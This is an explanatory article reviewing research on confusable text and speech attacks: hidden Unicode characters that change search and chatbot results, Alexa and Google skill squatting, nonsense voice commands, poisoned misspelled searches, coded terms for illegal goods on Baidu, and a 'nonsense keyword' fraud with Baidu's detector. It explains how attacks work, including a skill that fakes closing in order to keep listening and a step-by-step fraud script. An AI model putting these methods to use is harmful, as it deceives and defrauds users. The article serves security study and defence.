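The smaller figures are hard to interpret because a chatbot can cite different pages and choose different words when someone asks the same question twice. The researchers report their figures relative to an unaltered control but don't say whether the control was a second run of the same title, so some of the change may be normal variation. The near-total change from reversed text and look-alikes is too large for normal variation to explain.

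Those results show only that the chatbots answered differently. A reply with new sources may be correct, or the chatbot may have failed to understand the title. The researchers didn't measure whether either chatbot cited their altered pages, so the experiment doesn't show that a promoter could plant an answer. Bing's chatbot has since become Copilot, Bard has become Gemini, and both now use newer models.

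A chatbot that searches the web also has to read the pages it finds. To test this step separately, the researchers made hidden changes to 500 news articles and gave them to three free summarizing programs. The summaries shared very little wording with those of the unaltered articles, but they weren't necessarily wrong. For an article about a director leaving the film *Wonder Woman*, the summaries of the altered and unaltered versions scored 0.01 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, yet both reported that she was no longer making it.

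The clearest result outside the search engines came from Grammarly's plagiarism checker, which looks for existing text that matches a document. It failed to flag any of the 50 famous quotations that the researchers pasted in with hidden changes.

### Conditions the experiment left out

Both tests on the researchers' site were easier than a real attack because each altered page competed with a few hundred others at most. The promoter's pages would have to reach the first page of results for the entire web. Few other pages would contain the same altered name, which would help the promoter, but the engine might correct the name to the intended word and return genuine pages about it. The open-web test had no planted pages, so the researchers never tested the whole scenario.

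The researchers also altered entire articles on the test site, character by character, whereas Boucher's version of the scenario needs only one unusual character in the drug's name. A page with a single altered word still has plenty of normal text that a plain search could match, so it might be harder to hide from a regulator who searches for the illness the drug is supposed to cure.

Randomly chosen look-alike characters can appear slightly wrong on screen, which might make a reader suspicious. On Elasticsearch, a set chosen by hand to look more natural worked just as well.

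The missing pages matter most for Bing. If it had indexed 40 pages of one kind, for example, a rate of 71% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Bing's weakness is clear from the overall pattern, but the ranking of the different changes is not reliable. The hiding rates also count only indexed pages, so they wouldn't reflect the protection users would get from an engine that refused to index oddly coded text.

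On the other hand, a fraudster might get pages indexed more easily than the researchers did. Their site consisted of eight near-copies of Wikipedia articles, and search engines have good reason to skip duplicates. New text about a new drug wouldn't be a duplicate.

The API results may also differ from what people see on Google's own site. Google warns that its programmable search covers only part of its index, even when set to search the whole web, and leaves out features such as personalized results. This is a bigger problem for the open-web test than for the tests on the researchers' own pages, which they knew Google had indexed.

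Finally, the victim has to copy the altered name, or select it and use a browser's search command. The researchers correctly argue that the attack needs only some readers to do this, but they have no figures on how many would. Readers seem most likely to copy a name that is long, unfamiliar and hard to spell, like the one in the researchers' example.

### What has changed since 2023

Boucher and colleagues notified the companies behind the two commercial engines before they released the paper. Neither the paper nor Boucher's blog post reports a reply. The team had earlier warned companies about hidden characters in translators and other language services. Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, reports that more than two years after those warnings, the companies had changed almost nothing. The one exception was Google Translate, which appeared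 to resist look-alikes and invisible characters but not direction controls. This partial fix in Translate is not evidence that Google has fixed Search.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the search experiment, and the original method is becoming impossible to use. Microsoft retired its public Bing search APIs on 11 August 2025. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* relayed reports that large customers such as DuckDuckGo would keep their access. Microsoft pointed other customers to a tool that supplies Bing results to AI agents. Google's API is closed to new customers and will shut down on 1 January 2027, according to its *Custom Search JSON API* page. Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* says that new search engines can cover at most 50 chosen domains, and that anyone who needs the whole web must apply for a separate service.

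Researchers could still paste altered names into the ordinary search pages by hand, which would be closer to what a victim does. They would now need to check the AI-written answers as well as the links. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover hidden characters in Google's AI Overviews or AI Mode. The language model might recognize the altered name and search for it with normal letters, which would defeat the attack. But if it searched for the name as pasted and found only the promoter's pages, it could present their claims as fact in a single answer.

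## Sound-alike names and misheard commands on voice assistants

When someone asks a voice assistant for a skill called Sail, the speech recogniser may transcribe the name as "sale". If another developer has published a skill called Sale, the assistant may open that one instead.

Researchers call it skill squatting when a developer deliberately gives a skill a name that sounds like another skill's. It resembles registering a misspelled web address, except that the user doesn't have to make a mistake. It became easier in 2017, when Amazon began letting people start a skill by saying its name, without first enabling it in their account.

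### Words that Alexa gets wrong in the same way

*Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2018) measured how often Alexa mistakes one word for another. The researchers built a skill that returned Alexa's transcripts and used it to test 11,460 recordings of single words. The recordings came from a linguistics project in which 60 Americans from six dialect regions, half of them women, read out 188 words. Alexa sometimes transcribed the same recording differently, so the researchers sent each recording 50 times, all within 24 hours in January 2018.

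Alexa transcribed 68.9% of the words correctly. It always got "forecast", "robin" and "tiger" right, but it got about 9% of the words wrong every time. Most of those were short, such as "bean", "calm" and "coal".

The test probably overstates Alexa's error rate in everyday use. The researchers counted it as an error when Alexa confused "sail" with "sale", but a person who heard the word alone couldn't tell which was meant either. In a full sentence, the other words usually make that clear.

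Many of the errors would be useless to an attacker, who has to choose a skill's name in advance. Alexa turned "unadvised" into 147 different things, including "hundred biased". The researchers therefore looked for words that Alexa got wrong more than half the time, with a single wrong answer making up more than half of the errors. They found 24 among the 188 words, or about 13%. (The paper's introduction gives 12.7% as a share of errors, but it is a share of words.)

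| Cause of the error | Words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One sound changed | 10 | "wet" became "what" |
| Same sound, different spelling | 8 | "sail" became "sale" |
| Compound word split in two | 2 | "outdoors" became "out doors" |
| Misspelled transcript | 1 | "preferably" became "preferrably" |
| No clear cause | 3 | "mill" became "no" |

### How often the wrong skill opened

To test whether these errors could open the wrong skill, Kumar and colleagues randomly split the speakers into two groups of 30. In the first group's recordings, 27 words had a predictable error. For each word, they made one skill with the intended name and another named after the error. They then requested the intended skill using the second group's voices, five times per speaker.

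The wrong skill opened at least once for 25 of the 27 words (93%), and more than half the time for 18 of them.

| Skill requested | Squatting skill | Requests that opened the squatting skill |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Call | 100% |
| Sail | Sale | 95.0% |
| Luck | Lock | 81.9% |
| Calm | Com | 67.9% |
| Full | Four | 26.8% |
| Bean | Been | 17.8% |
| Boil | Boyle | 0% |

A word that Alexa always transcribes wrongly isn't necessarily easy to squat. Alexa had never transcribed "bean" or "boil" correctly, yet it sent fewer than half of the requests for Bean and none of those for Boil to the squatting skill. Kumar and colleagues suspect that Alexa considers fewer possibilities when it chooses between skills than when it transcribes free speech. That could help the intended skill as well as the squatter, because people are more likely to say "boil" when a skill has that name. The attack on a skill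 called Loud failed because "louder" is one of Alexa's own commands, and Alexa turned up the volume instead.

The researchers ran these tests in Amazon's developer environment and did not publish the squatting skills, so that no real user would open one by accident. The rates might differ in the public store, which then listed about 25,000 skills. The researchers had also chosen the 27 words because Alexa got them wrong, so the 93% is not the share of all skills that an attacker could take over. Only 31 skill names in the store, including Quick Calm and Test Your Luck, contained one of the 24 error-prone words from the full set of recordings.

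A later article by Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2019) gives a more serious example. American Express has a skill for checking balances and moving money, which customers open by saying "Amex". When a skill called Am X was available, Alexa chose it every time. The real skill prompts customers who aren't signed in to sign in on their phones, so a squatter could show a nearly identical prompt and collect their passwords.

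### Predicting errors without recordings

An attacker who wants to know how Alexa mishears "Uber" would need recordings of many people saying it. Kumar and colleagues reduced the number of recordings needed by working with phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words. If Alexa confuses "luck" with "lock", which differ by one phoneme, it may also confuse "duck" with "dock" and "cluck" with "clock".

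To collect such confusions, their program lines up the sounds of each spoken word with the sounds of the transcript so that as many as possible match. For example, Alexa transcribed "absentee" as "apps and t". Most of the sounds match, so the program can record that "b" became "p" and "n" became "nd". When "consume" became "film", only the final "m" matched, so the program ignored the rest. To predict how a new word might be misheard, the program swaps in each confusion it has recorded and checks whether the result is an English word.

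The program predicted errors for 12,869 new words from Forvo, a website where volunteers record pronunciations. When the researchers played those recordings to Alexa, it made a predicted error on 3,606 of the words, or 28%. A prediction seems to have counted as correct even if Alexa made the error only occasionally, so many of these words may be poor targets. Even so, the predictions would save an attacker a lot of testing.

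The same method classed 72.5% of the skill names in the store as open to squatting. The researchers had no recordings of those names to check this figure against. Most of the program's predictions for single words were wrong, so the true share is probably much lower.

### Errors that affect some speakers more than others

Alexa transcribed 71.9% of the women's recordings correctly and 66.6% of the men's, and its accuracy also varied by region. Some errors were predictable for only one group, so a squatter could target that group. The table shows four of the 23 attacks that Kumar and colleagues tried.

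| Skill requested | Squatting skill | Target group | Success with that group | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fade | Feed | Mid-Atlantic speakers | 59.0% | 14.7% |
| Pal | Pow | Midland speakers | 65.9% | 37.7% |
| Full | Four | Men | 51.1% | 11.8% |
| Rip | Rap | Women | 97.9% | 66.7% |

The difference was statistically significant in 18 of the 23 cases. But there were only ten speakers from each region, so one or two unusual voices could account for much of a regional difference. Some of these attacks would also affect many people outside the target group. Two thirds of all requests for Rip went to Rap, so that attack would catch many men as well as women.

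### Polite words and longer names

A squatter can sometimes intercept a request even when the recogniser hears it correctly. *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2018) found that Alexa and Google Assistant picked the skill whose name matched the longest part of the request. Someone who said "open Capital One please" would normally reach the bank, but could reach a skill called Capital One Please if one existed.

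The researchers surveyed 156 owners of Amazon and Google speakers to find out how people phrase such requests. The survey listed several ways to open a skill called Sleep Sounds and asked which ones people tended to use. Among the Amazon owners, 64% chose "open Sleep Sounds please", as did 55% of the Google owners. Only 13% of the Amazon owners and 14% of the Google owners chose the plain "open Sleep Sounds". Adding words is clearly common, though people may tick more phrases on a list than they use at home.

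In the same survey, 28% of respondents said they had at some point opened a skill they didn't want. This figure doesn't measure how often that happens, because one remembered case was enough for a yes.

Zhang and colleagues then tested added words on ten skills from each store, with a synthetic voice making the requests.

| Squatting name | Opened on Alexa | Opened on Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
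| Name + "please" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "my" + name | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "the" + name | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Name + "app" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| "mai" + name | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Name + "plese" | not tested | 10 of 10 |

Google apparently filtered out names with certain extra words, but the filter checked spelling. Since the attack depended on how a name sounded, misspelling "please" was enough to get past the filter.

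The team also tested sound-alike names, such as "capital won" for "capital one". They chose 100 skills at random from each store, and five people asked for each skill twice. On average, Alexa misrecognised 45% of a person's requests and Google Assistant misrecognised 9.5%. The participants sat in a quiet room with the device a foot away, so errors might be more common in a busy kitchen.

As with typed text, context reduced errors. Alexa got 46% of the names wrong when a synthetic voice from Amazon spoke them alone, but 25% when the voice said "open" before each name.

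The researchers then named attack skills after the wrong transcripts of names that the assistants had misheard every time. Alexa opened 10 of 17 such skills with one synthetic voice and 12 of 17 with another. Google Assistant opened 4 of 7 with the first voice and 2 of 4 with the second. For example, a request for Florida Snake Quiz opened Florida State Quiz. These rates apply only to the names that were hardest to recognise.

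### Squatting skills in the public store

Unlike Kumar's team, Zhang and colleagues published some of their squatting skills. They submitted five to Amazon and one to Google, and all six passed review.

Four of the Amazon skills imitated Sleep and Relaxation Sounds, the most-reviewed skill in the store, which people opened by saying "sleep sounds". The imitations played sleep sounds and collected no private information, but they had fewer sounds and a different welcome message. The researchers also published a control skill, Incredible Fast Sleep, whose name was unlike any other skill's.

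*Dangerous Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2019), the final version of the study, reports that 2,699 people used the four skills in a month and gave them 21,308 commands. Not all of these people opened the skills by mistake. Detailed figures from the 2018 version, which cover three weeks, help to identify those who did.

| Spoken name | Users | Times a user quit at once, on average |
|---|---|---|
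| sleep sounds please | 325 | 0.61 |
| soothing sleep sounds | 294 | 0.73 |
| the sleep sounds | 144 | 0.33 |
| sleep sounds | 109 | 0.51 |
| incredible fast sleep (control) | 200 | 0.06 |

The control attracted 200 users, so a new skill evidently got some visitors without imitating another. But users quit the imitations immediately five to twelve times as often as they did the control. They also asked the imitations for things those skills couldn't do, and more than a fifth of these requests were for sounds that only the popular skill had. Some users had almost certainly meant to open the popular skill. The study can't show how many, because someone who chose Soothing Sleep Sounds deliberately might also leave quickly on finding so few sounds.

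The imitation with exactly the same spoken name as the original had the fewest users. Amazon allowed duplicate names, so Alexa could open either skill. But when someone added "please", the imitation with that word in its name was the best match, so Alexa opened it instead of the original.

A malicious skill could also pretend to close. Alexa passed the command "stop" to the running skill and relied on it to exit, so the skill could say "Goodbye", play a silent recording, and keep receiving transcripts of whatever people said nearby. Of 9,582 requests to the published skills, 485 were attempts to stop and 52 were attempts to switch to another skill, and an attacker could have exploited any of these attempts. Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to Amazon and Google in February 2018. Both companies acknowledged the problems, and Amazon began checking for silent recordings.

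### Searching the stores for squatters

Zhang and colleagues also built a scanner to look for confusable names already in the stores. It measures the edit distance between names in phonemes instead of letters, and swapping two sounds costs less if dictionaries often accept either of them in the same word:

WC(α, β) = 1 − [SF(α, β) + SF(β, α)] / [F(α) + F(β)]

F(α) is how often the sound α occurs in a list of words with two accepted pronunciations, and SF(α, β) is how often β replaces it. Suppose two sounds occur 300 and 200 times and replace each other 100 times in total. The weight for swapping them is 1 − 100/500 = 0.8.

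The scanner flagged a pair of names if the pronunciation distance between them was 1 or less. This limit was strict because the names that assistants misheard in the earlier tests had distances of 1.8 with synthetic voices and 3.4 with human ones. The scanner also checked for added words such as "please" and "my".

In November 2017, the scanner flagged 4,718 of 19,670 Alexa skills, or 24%. Nearly half of these merely had the same name as another skill (66 were called "cat facts"). Excluding them left 2,630, or 13% of the total. Google banned duplicate names and had only 1,001 skills, of which the scanner flagged four.

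Two developers can easily think of similar names, so a confusable name isn't proof of an attack. One of the few that looked deliberate was "me a dog fact". It makes no sense as a name, but it would catch people who say "tell me a dog fact" when they want the popular skill "dog fact".

Kumar and colleagues searched the store a month later with their own method and found 381 confusable pairs. They had no clear evidence that anyone had squatted on purpose, but they found that Phish Geek, which offers facts about the rock band Phish, had been confused with Fish Geek, which offers facts about fish. A reviewer of Phish Geek complained of hearing things like "Some fish have fangs!"

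In January 2020, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues collected 90,194 different skills from the Alexa stores of seven countries for *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, the largest search for sound-alike names. They compared the spoken names in the US store using three standard ways of coding words by sound, and found 338 pairs with an average similarity of at least 0.96 out of 1. They then removed by hand any pairs that sounded different when spoken, such as "github stats" and "github status". In a talk about the study, they said that detecting squatting had been harder than they expected.

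The researchers ended up with 85 pairs of skill names. In 32 of these, the names used different words or spellings that sound alike, such as "hear motivation" and "here motivation". Another 29 differed by a spelling variant or mistake, 18 by punctuation and six by spacing. In some pairs, one developer had registered both spellings of a name, probably to make the skill easier to open. The researchers concluded that there was no systematic malicious squatting.

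They also tested 36 of the pairs on an Echo. In 28 cases, Alexa opened the same skill whichever name the synthetic voice read. This was usually the skill with the standard spelling, such as "snake facts" rather than "snek facts", so a squatter who misspells a popular name will tend to fail. Squatting works better when the target has an unusual name and the squatter uses a word that the recogniser is more likely to return, as with the squatter's Call and the target's Coal.

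### How far the search supports the claim of little abuse

The 85 pairs are not evidence that squatting declined after 2017, because the three teams used different methods and limits. Lentzsch and colleagues' limit would have excluded "sleep sounds please" as a match for "sleep sounds", so their search was likely to miss the kind of name that attracted the most users in Zhang's experiment.

The skill's listing may not reveal an attack either. A skill runs on its developer's own server, and Amazon didn't review changes made there after approval. Lentzsch and colleagues demonstrated this with a trip planner that began asking users for their phone numbers after Amazon approved it. They also published skills under the developer names Microsoft, Samsung, Ring and Withings, though a reviewer stopped them from using Philips.

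They add that Amazon may have introduced countermeasures after the earlier studies, which could explain why they found so little squatting. A search on one date also misses squatting skills that Amazon had already removed. The study is good evidence that obvious squatting on a large scale was rare in the US store in early 2020, but much weaker evidence about a few careful attackers, who might need to imitate only one bank's name.

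Accidental mix-ups may have been more common than deliberate ones. In the US store, 9,948 Alexa skills shared a spoken name with another skill, and 81 used the name "space facts". Lentzsch and colleagues tested 50 pairs of skills with identical names and different numbers of ratings, and Alexa opened the one with more ratings in 40 of them. But that skill may have had more ratings because Alexa kept opening it. When the researchers published two skills with the same name, Alexa opened the newer one. It still did so after 12 volunteers had rated the older one, so an attacker could not have relied on fake ratings to make Alexa choose their skill.

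Amazon rejected the study's security claims, as Threatpost (2021) reported.

### Nonsense words and slips of the tongue

Squatting diverts a request that a person has made. In *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant and Missense Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (2019), Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith looked for sounds that mean nothing to people but that an assistant accepts as a command.

A speech recogniser tries to match any sound it receives to real words. When the researchers said "voo terg spron" three times, Google Assistant transcribed it differently each time, as "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom". To exploit this, they took commands such as "turn off light", changed the consonants at the start of each word, and discarded any result that was a real English word. They then used a speech synthesiser to read out the remaining nonsense.

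The researchers generated candidates in batches of 100 until they had 15 that worked as "Hey Google" and three for each of five commands. They found none for a sixth command, "who am I". In one successful attempt at "Hey Google", the transcript first read "change", then "JD", then "hey dude" and finally "hey Google" as the Assistant processed the sound. The recogniser's preference for likely phrases may have helped the attack, because once it has transcribed one nonsense word as "turn", the rest of a familiar command becomes more probable.

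The researchers then combined the wake-up phrases with the commands and played all 225 combinations from a phone. They played some of the successful recordings to native English speakers and asked what they could make out. Several nonsense phrases triggered a command, but listeners could not understand them. In a separate test, the researchers got an Alexa skill to act on sentences that meant something quite different from the intended command.

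The experiment was small, and the researchers kept generating phrases until they had enough, so the number that worked is weak evidence of how easy such phrases are to find. They also ran Google Assistant on a computer rather than a home speaker. A real attacker would have to play the sounds within range of the victim's microphone, whereas a squatter can wait for people anywhere to say the name.

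An assistant can also take the wrong action after transcribing every word correctly. A component called an intent classifier matches the text to one of the skill's actions, based on sample sentences supplied by the developer. If a banking skill has one action for "pay my card" and another for "pay by card", a customer who says one small word wrong could trigger the wrong one.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (a different team from Zhang and Mi's) built a tool called LipFuzzer to find such cases, described in *Life after Speech Recognition*. It varies a skill's sample commands in ways that people commonly misspeak, then looks for versions that the classifier misinterprets. An attacker could exploit these errors, according to the paper, but a developer could also use the tool to find and fix them. *Semantic-Fuzzing-Based Empirical Analysis of Voice Assistant Systems of Asian Symbol Languages* adapts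 the approach to Chinese, with rules based on speech errors, hesitations and alternative wordings. Like CheckList's tests of text classifiers, these tools find inputs that cause errors but don't measure how often people say them.

### Reported accidents

Some assistants have acted on speech that nobody meant as a command. Kumar and colleagues (2019) mention an Amazon Echo in Oregon that recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of the owner's contacts. An Echo needs a wake word, an instruction and a recipient to send a message, so it presumably mistook several parts of the conversation for commands.

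The same article describes a television report in San Diego about a girl who had used an Echo to buy a dollhouse. The broadcast reportedly caused viewers' speakers to order dollhouses. The recogniser probably got the words right, and the problem was that the speakers responded to a voice on television.

Neither accident involved a squatting skill. The mix-up in the Phish Geek complaint is closer to what a squatter would try to cause, though the only harm was unwanted information about fish.

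### What newer assistants might change

These experiments tested Alexa and Google Assistant as they were between about 2017 and 2020. Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini now use large language models, so the old success rates may not apply to them.

A language model could prevent some mix-ups by using the whole request. If someone asks Am X for their credit card balance, the model might identify the service as American Express, or prompt them to confirm before opening a service they have never used. But a model that chooses services by their descriptions could introduce a different weakness, because a squatter can imitate a description as easily as a name. Users might not name a service, and so have less reason to notice when the wrong one opens.

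To adapt Kumar's test to these assistants, researchers would need to try full requests as well as bare names, and count both how often the assistant opens the wrong service and how often it asks for confirmation. They would also need to repeat each request many times, since even Alexa in 2018 gave different answers to the same recording.

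## Misspelled and invented search terms used by fraudsters

A fraudster's page targeting a misspelled search term gets visitors only if the search engine does not correct the misspelling. *Measuring and Analyzing Search Engine Poisoning of Linguistic Collisions* (Joslin, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes four ways Google responds to a search term, depending on its confidence that the term is misspelled.

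| Response | What the searcher sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the term | "Showing results for" the corrected term | adoeb |
| Mix in results for the corrected term | "Including results for" the corrected term | adobec |
| Suggest a correction | "Did you mean", followed by the corrected term | adube |
| Do nothing | Results for the term as typed | cilis |

Replacing the misspelled term protects searchers almost completely, because the planted page appears only if they insist on the original spelling. When the engine mixes results for both spellings, the planted page competes with pages about the correct word. A suggestion protects only people who notice and click it, since the results below it are still for the misspelling.

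The last example, "cilis", is one letter short of Cialis, a drug for erectile dysfunction. According to Joslin and colleagues, it is also an Esperanto word meaning "chilis", so the engine can't determine whether the searcher made a mistake. They call a misspelling that is a real word in some language a linguistic-collision misspelling.

Most of these collisions are with English. Google Translate, which the researchers used to identify the languages, classed 57% of the misspellings as English and less than 3% as Arabic, the next most common language. Many of the English ones are probably ordinary real-word errors, such as "poke" for "poker". The true share of English could be lower, because Google Translate may also label a string English when no other language fits it better.

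### 1.77 million misspelled searches

To find out how often such misspellings lead to malicious sites, Joslin and colleagues started with correctly spelled keywords. Some came from 13 categories in English and Chinese, including drugs, gambling, cars and jewellery. Others were names of websites from the 10,000 most popular, as ranked by Alexa (the web-ranking service, not Amazon's voice assistant).

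A program misspelled each English keyword by making the usual single edits and trying wrong vowels, turning "Cialis" into "ciallis", "cailis" and "ciolis", for example. For Chinese keywords, it imitated mistakes people make when typing in pinyin, which spells Chinese sounds in Latin letters. Someone who types "majiang" to search for the tile game mahjong can pick the characters for sesame sauce by mistake.

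Searching for every possible misspelling would have taken too long, so the researchers trained a small neural network on dictionary words to predict which misspellings looked like real words. On the names of the 1,000 most popular sites, for which they also did the full search, using the network was 2.84 times as efficient as picking misspellings at random.

They sent 1.77 million misspellings to Google and Baidu, China's largest search engine, and checked the first page of results for links on public blacklists of malicious sites. Of the uncorrected terms, 1.19% led to at least one blacklisted link. Misspelled names of popular websites also led to blacklisted links, even for lower-ranked sites. Among English keywords, drug, gambling and adult terms led to blacklisted links about four times as often as terms in other categories.

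The paper describes the 1.19% both as a share of search terms and as a share of results, but the researchers' conference slides make clear that it is the share of misspellings whose first page of ten results includes blacklisted links. A person who makes one of these uncorrected errors therefore has roughly a 1 in 84 chance of seeing a malicious link, and would still have to click on it. The risk would be much higher if 1.19% of all results were malicious. If those links were spread evenly, about 11% of first pages would contain at least one (1 − 0.9881¹⁰).

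Most misspelled searches are safer than that, because the engines usually correct the spelling. They left only 15.2% of the English misspellings and 7.7% of the Chinese ones uncorrected. If the 1.19% applied equally to both languages, about one English misspelling in 550 would be both uncorrected and dangerous. These figures count each distinct misspelling once, however often people search for it, so the risk per search could be quite different.

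### How much of this was deliberate

A malicious page can appear in the results for a misspelling even if nobody planned it. Few pages contain an unusual word, so a spam page stuffed with thousands of words could rank for "cilis" by accident. The most common malicious domain in the English results was 0catch.com, a free web host, with 109 different pages that appeared in 732 searches. That is nearly seven searches per page, which suggests that the pages matched many terms rather than each being written for one misspelling. Another domain had 58 pages that appeared in 58 searches, so its pages may have been made for particular terms.

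The higher rate for drugs, gambling and adult terms is also ambiguous. Fraudsters may choose misspellings of profitable words, or there may just be more spam about these subjects.

Joslin and colleagues also found that phones accounted for 57% of searches for the correctly spelled English keywords, but 85% of searches for the misspellings that led to malicious sites. In Chinese, the figures were 60% and 79%. People probably make more mistakes on a small touch screen, and the fraudsters may benefit from this without having targeted phone users.

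The study is also several years old. Google announced a new spelling system in 2020, so the share of uncorrected misspellings has probably changed. Blacklists can only identify sites that someone has already reported.

### Respellings shared by buyers and sellers

Some people misspell search terms on purpose because they know the plain word is blocked. *How to Learn Klingon Without a Dictionary* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2017) studies how Chinese sellers of illegal goods and their customers used such terms on Baidu. Baidu kept a list of banned words and removed matching sites, so sellers and customers needed terms that weren't on the list.

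The researchers found five ways of making one:

- **Invent a phrase.** "Three-shout dolphin" was the name of a new gambling machine.
- **Give an existing word a new meaning.** "Ice skating" meant taking methamphetamine.
- **Use a word that sounds similar.** The word for spinach, "bocai", stood for gambling, which is also "bocai" but with different tones.
- **Use a character that looks similar.** A gambling service called "fortune colour entertainment" reappeared ten days later as "apricot colour entertainment", because the first characters of the two names look alike.
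- **Switch to another set of characters.** Sellers wrote phone numbers in a mixture of digits and Chinese numerals.

Baidu gave the team its search counts for 27 August to 10 October 2016, which show that people used the altered spellings. The clearest example is Mark Six, or "liuhecai", a lottery legal in Hong Kong but banned in mainland China.

| How people wrote it | Searches in 45 days |
|---|---|
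| The normal three characters | 17,443 |
| Without the last character | 16,212 |
| "Liu" plus the character for "box", also pronounced "he" | 1,560 |
| "Liu" plus the character for "and", also pronounced "he" | 1,339 |
| The digit 6 plus the normal second character | 1,142 |
| In Latin letters, as "liuhecai" | 1,110 |

The ten most common variants together had 22,870 searches, more than the normal spelling. But most of those searches were for the version without the last character, which is also the name of a district of Nanjing, so some of the people searching for it were probably not looking for a lottery. The other nine variants had 6,658 searches, a bit over a third as many as the normal spelling.

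Yang and colleagues built a system that collected coded terms automatically. It extracted phrases from known spam pages, searched Baidu for each one, and kept a phrase if Baidu's existing security scanners flagged several of the results. It then ran the same test on the related searches that Baidu suggested. Baidu bases these suggestions partly on what a person searches for next after clicking on none of the results, so buyers who try several spellings make each one easier for others to find.

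The system found 478,879 terms, and its accuracy on a checked sample was 94.3%. Most of the terms were longer phrases, such as "where to buy heroin in Beijing" with an ordinary or a coded word for the drug, so the number of respellings is much smaller. The terms were built around 1,522 core words, many of them spelled normally. Even so, Baidu found that many of the terms were missing from its own list and added them.

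Advertisements also got past Baidu's checks. When the researchers searched for the 1,522 core words, 259 of them (17%) brought up ads that should have been banned. One, for a prohibited type of knife, came from the large shopping site Tmall and didn't lead to any particular seller. Tmall had apparently bought large numbers of keywords automatically without knowing what they meant.

The team also tried 120 of the terms on Google and Bing and found underground promotion on both, but it published results for only a dozen, so there is no overall rate to compare with Baidu's. *Into the Dark*, a 2024 study, shows that pornography and gambling sites were still getting into search results by other means. Their promoters abused the internal search pages of ordinary websites, which often repeat whatever someone searches for. The study counted 3.2 million abused pages on 10,209 websites in Baidu's data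 and confirmed the practice on Google and Bing.

### A trading platform that nobody else has heard of

Coded terms work because the buyer knows what they mean, but in a newer fraud the victim has never seen the term and searches for it to check that it is genuine. In *NOKEScam*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this fraud with Baidu and called the invented terms "nonsense keywords". About 94% of the pages they found imitated sites for trading online game accounts, and the rest offered pornography or gambling.

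The typical fraud goes like this:

1. The fraudster invents a name, such as "ZuNuYou", and puts it in the title of a fake trading site. The "you" at the end suggests the Chinese word for a game. The fraudster then submits the page to the search engine or waits for its crawler to find it.
2. In a game's chat window, the fraudster offers a player a high price for their account, say $1,000, and suggests using ZuNuYou for the sale.
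3. If the player hesitates, the fraudster tells them to look the platform up, and may claim that the search engine has certified it.
4. The player searches for the name. No other page contains it, so the fake site comes first.
5. The player makes the sale and tries to withdraw the money. The site says that they entered incorrect details, freezes their balance and asks for a deposit of perhaps $200 to release it. After the player pays, it asks for more.
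6. If the player gets suspicious, the "buyer" complains of having lost money too, blames the player's mistake, and may threaten to call the police.

Boucher's team had tested a similar idea in 2023 with hidden characters in planted pages. These fraudsters get the same effect with a visible word that anyone can type.

Giving victims a name to search for instead of a link also lets fraudsters get around chat platforms' blocks on suspicious links. Among 1,347 complaints that mentioned where the victim got the name, the source was in-game chat in 64% and a messaging service such as WeChat in 22%.

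It is hard for fraudsters to find a name that appears nowhere else on the web and is still easy to type, but once they have one, they don't need the usual tricks for pushing a page up the rankings. Most of the names had three Chinese characters. Some added what looked like a version number, and 2,463 included the name of the technology company Tencent to make the site seem official. When Baidu blocked a page, the fraudsters often used the same name on a new one, which suggests they didn't want to waste it.

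### How Baidu's detector works

The detector looks for fake sites among pages that Baidu has just added to its index, before many people can find them. Baidu adds about 2 billion pages an hour, far too many to analyse with a large model, so the detector uses a fast test to discard nearly all of them and runs slower tests only on the rest.

The detector first looks for invented names in page titles. Chinese has no spaces between words, so software has to decide where each word starts and ends by looking for characters that often occur together. It recognizes "game trading platform" as ordinary words, but it splits "ZuNuYou" into three separate characters because they never form a word. The detector flags a title that contains at least three such characters in a row. It treats a number or a group of Latin letters as one character, so adding "2753" to the name doesn't hide it. This step reduces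 the 2 billion pages to tens of thousands.

Second, the detector searches Baidu for each suspicious name and counts the first-page results whose titles contain it. An honest business with an odd name usually has several pages, or other sites mention it. If the name appears in no more than one title, the page stays on the list.

Third, a version of BERT classifies the page as normal, game fraud, gambling or pornography based on its title and short description. This protects harmless pages with rare names, such as personal websites. Baidu's staff then check the result before removing anything.

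Liu and colleagues examined 700 of the flagged pages by hand and found that about 99% were fraudulent, so the detector's flags were rarely wrong. A sample of flagged pages can't show how many fraudulent pages the detector missed, so the researchers relied on user complaints for that.

The same approach could work in English. The team published code that looks for words missing from Wikipedia's vocabulary and for unlikely combinations of common words. English might be harder because real companies often have invented names, which would send more legitimate pages to the later steps. The researchers had no real English search engine data to test this.

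### What the fraudsters did next

Between 17 August 2023 and 2 April 2024, the detector found 153,975 invented terms on 68,863 domain names. One group seems responsible for 104,204 of the terms, about two thirds. The researchers identified groups by similar page titles and shared registration details, so they may have merged separate gangs that used the same template.

At first, the fraudsters put many pages on each domain. When new pages stopped appearing in search results, they apparently concluded that Baidu was blocking the domains, and they started buying more domains. The figures in the table are totals divided by the number of days with data.

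| Period | Terms found per day | Domains per 100 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 17 August to 17 October 2023 | 2,845 | 11 |
| 18 October to 22 November 2023 | 1,597 | 55 |
| 23 November 2023 to 2 April 2024 | 233 | 80 |

By the end, the fraudsters were using about seven times as many domains per term, but the new domains didn't help, because the detector checks the name in the title. They also tried to hide the name by adding news text to the title. One title began with "YiYiYou / Hot Games" and then described speeches at a seminar about Chinese foreign policy. Long titles sometimes got past the detector, but they made the page look strange to the people it was supposed to fool.

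After the detector started, complaints to Baidu fell from an average of 384 a week to about six, a 64-fold reduction. This is a fairer figure than the 194-fold reduction Liu and colleagues describe, which compares the worst week (777 complaints) with one of the best (four).

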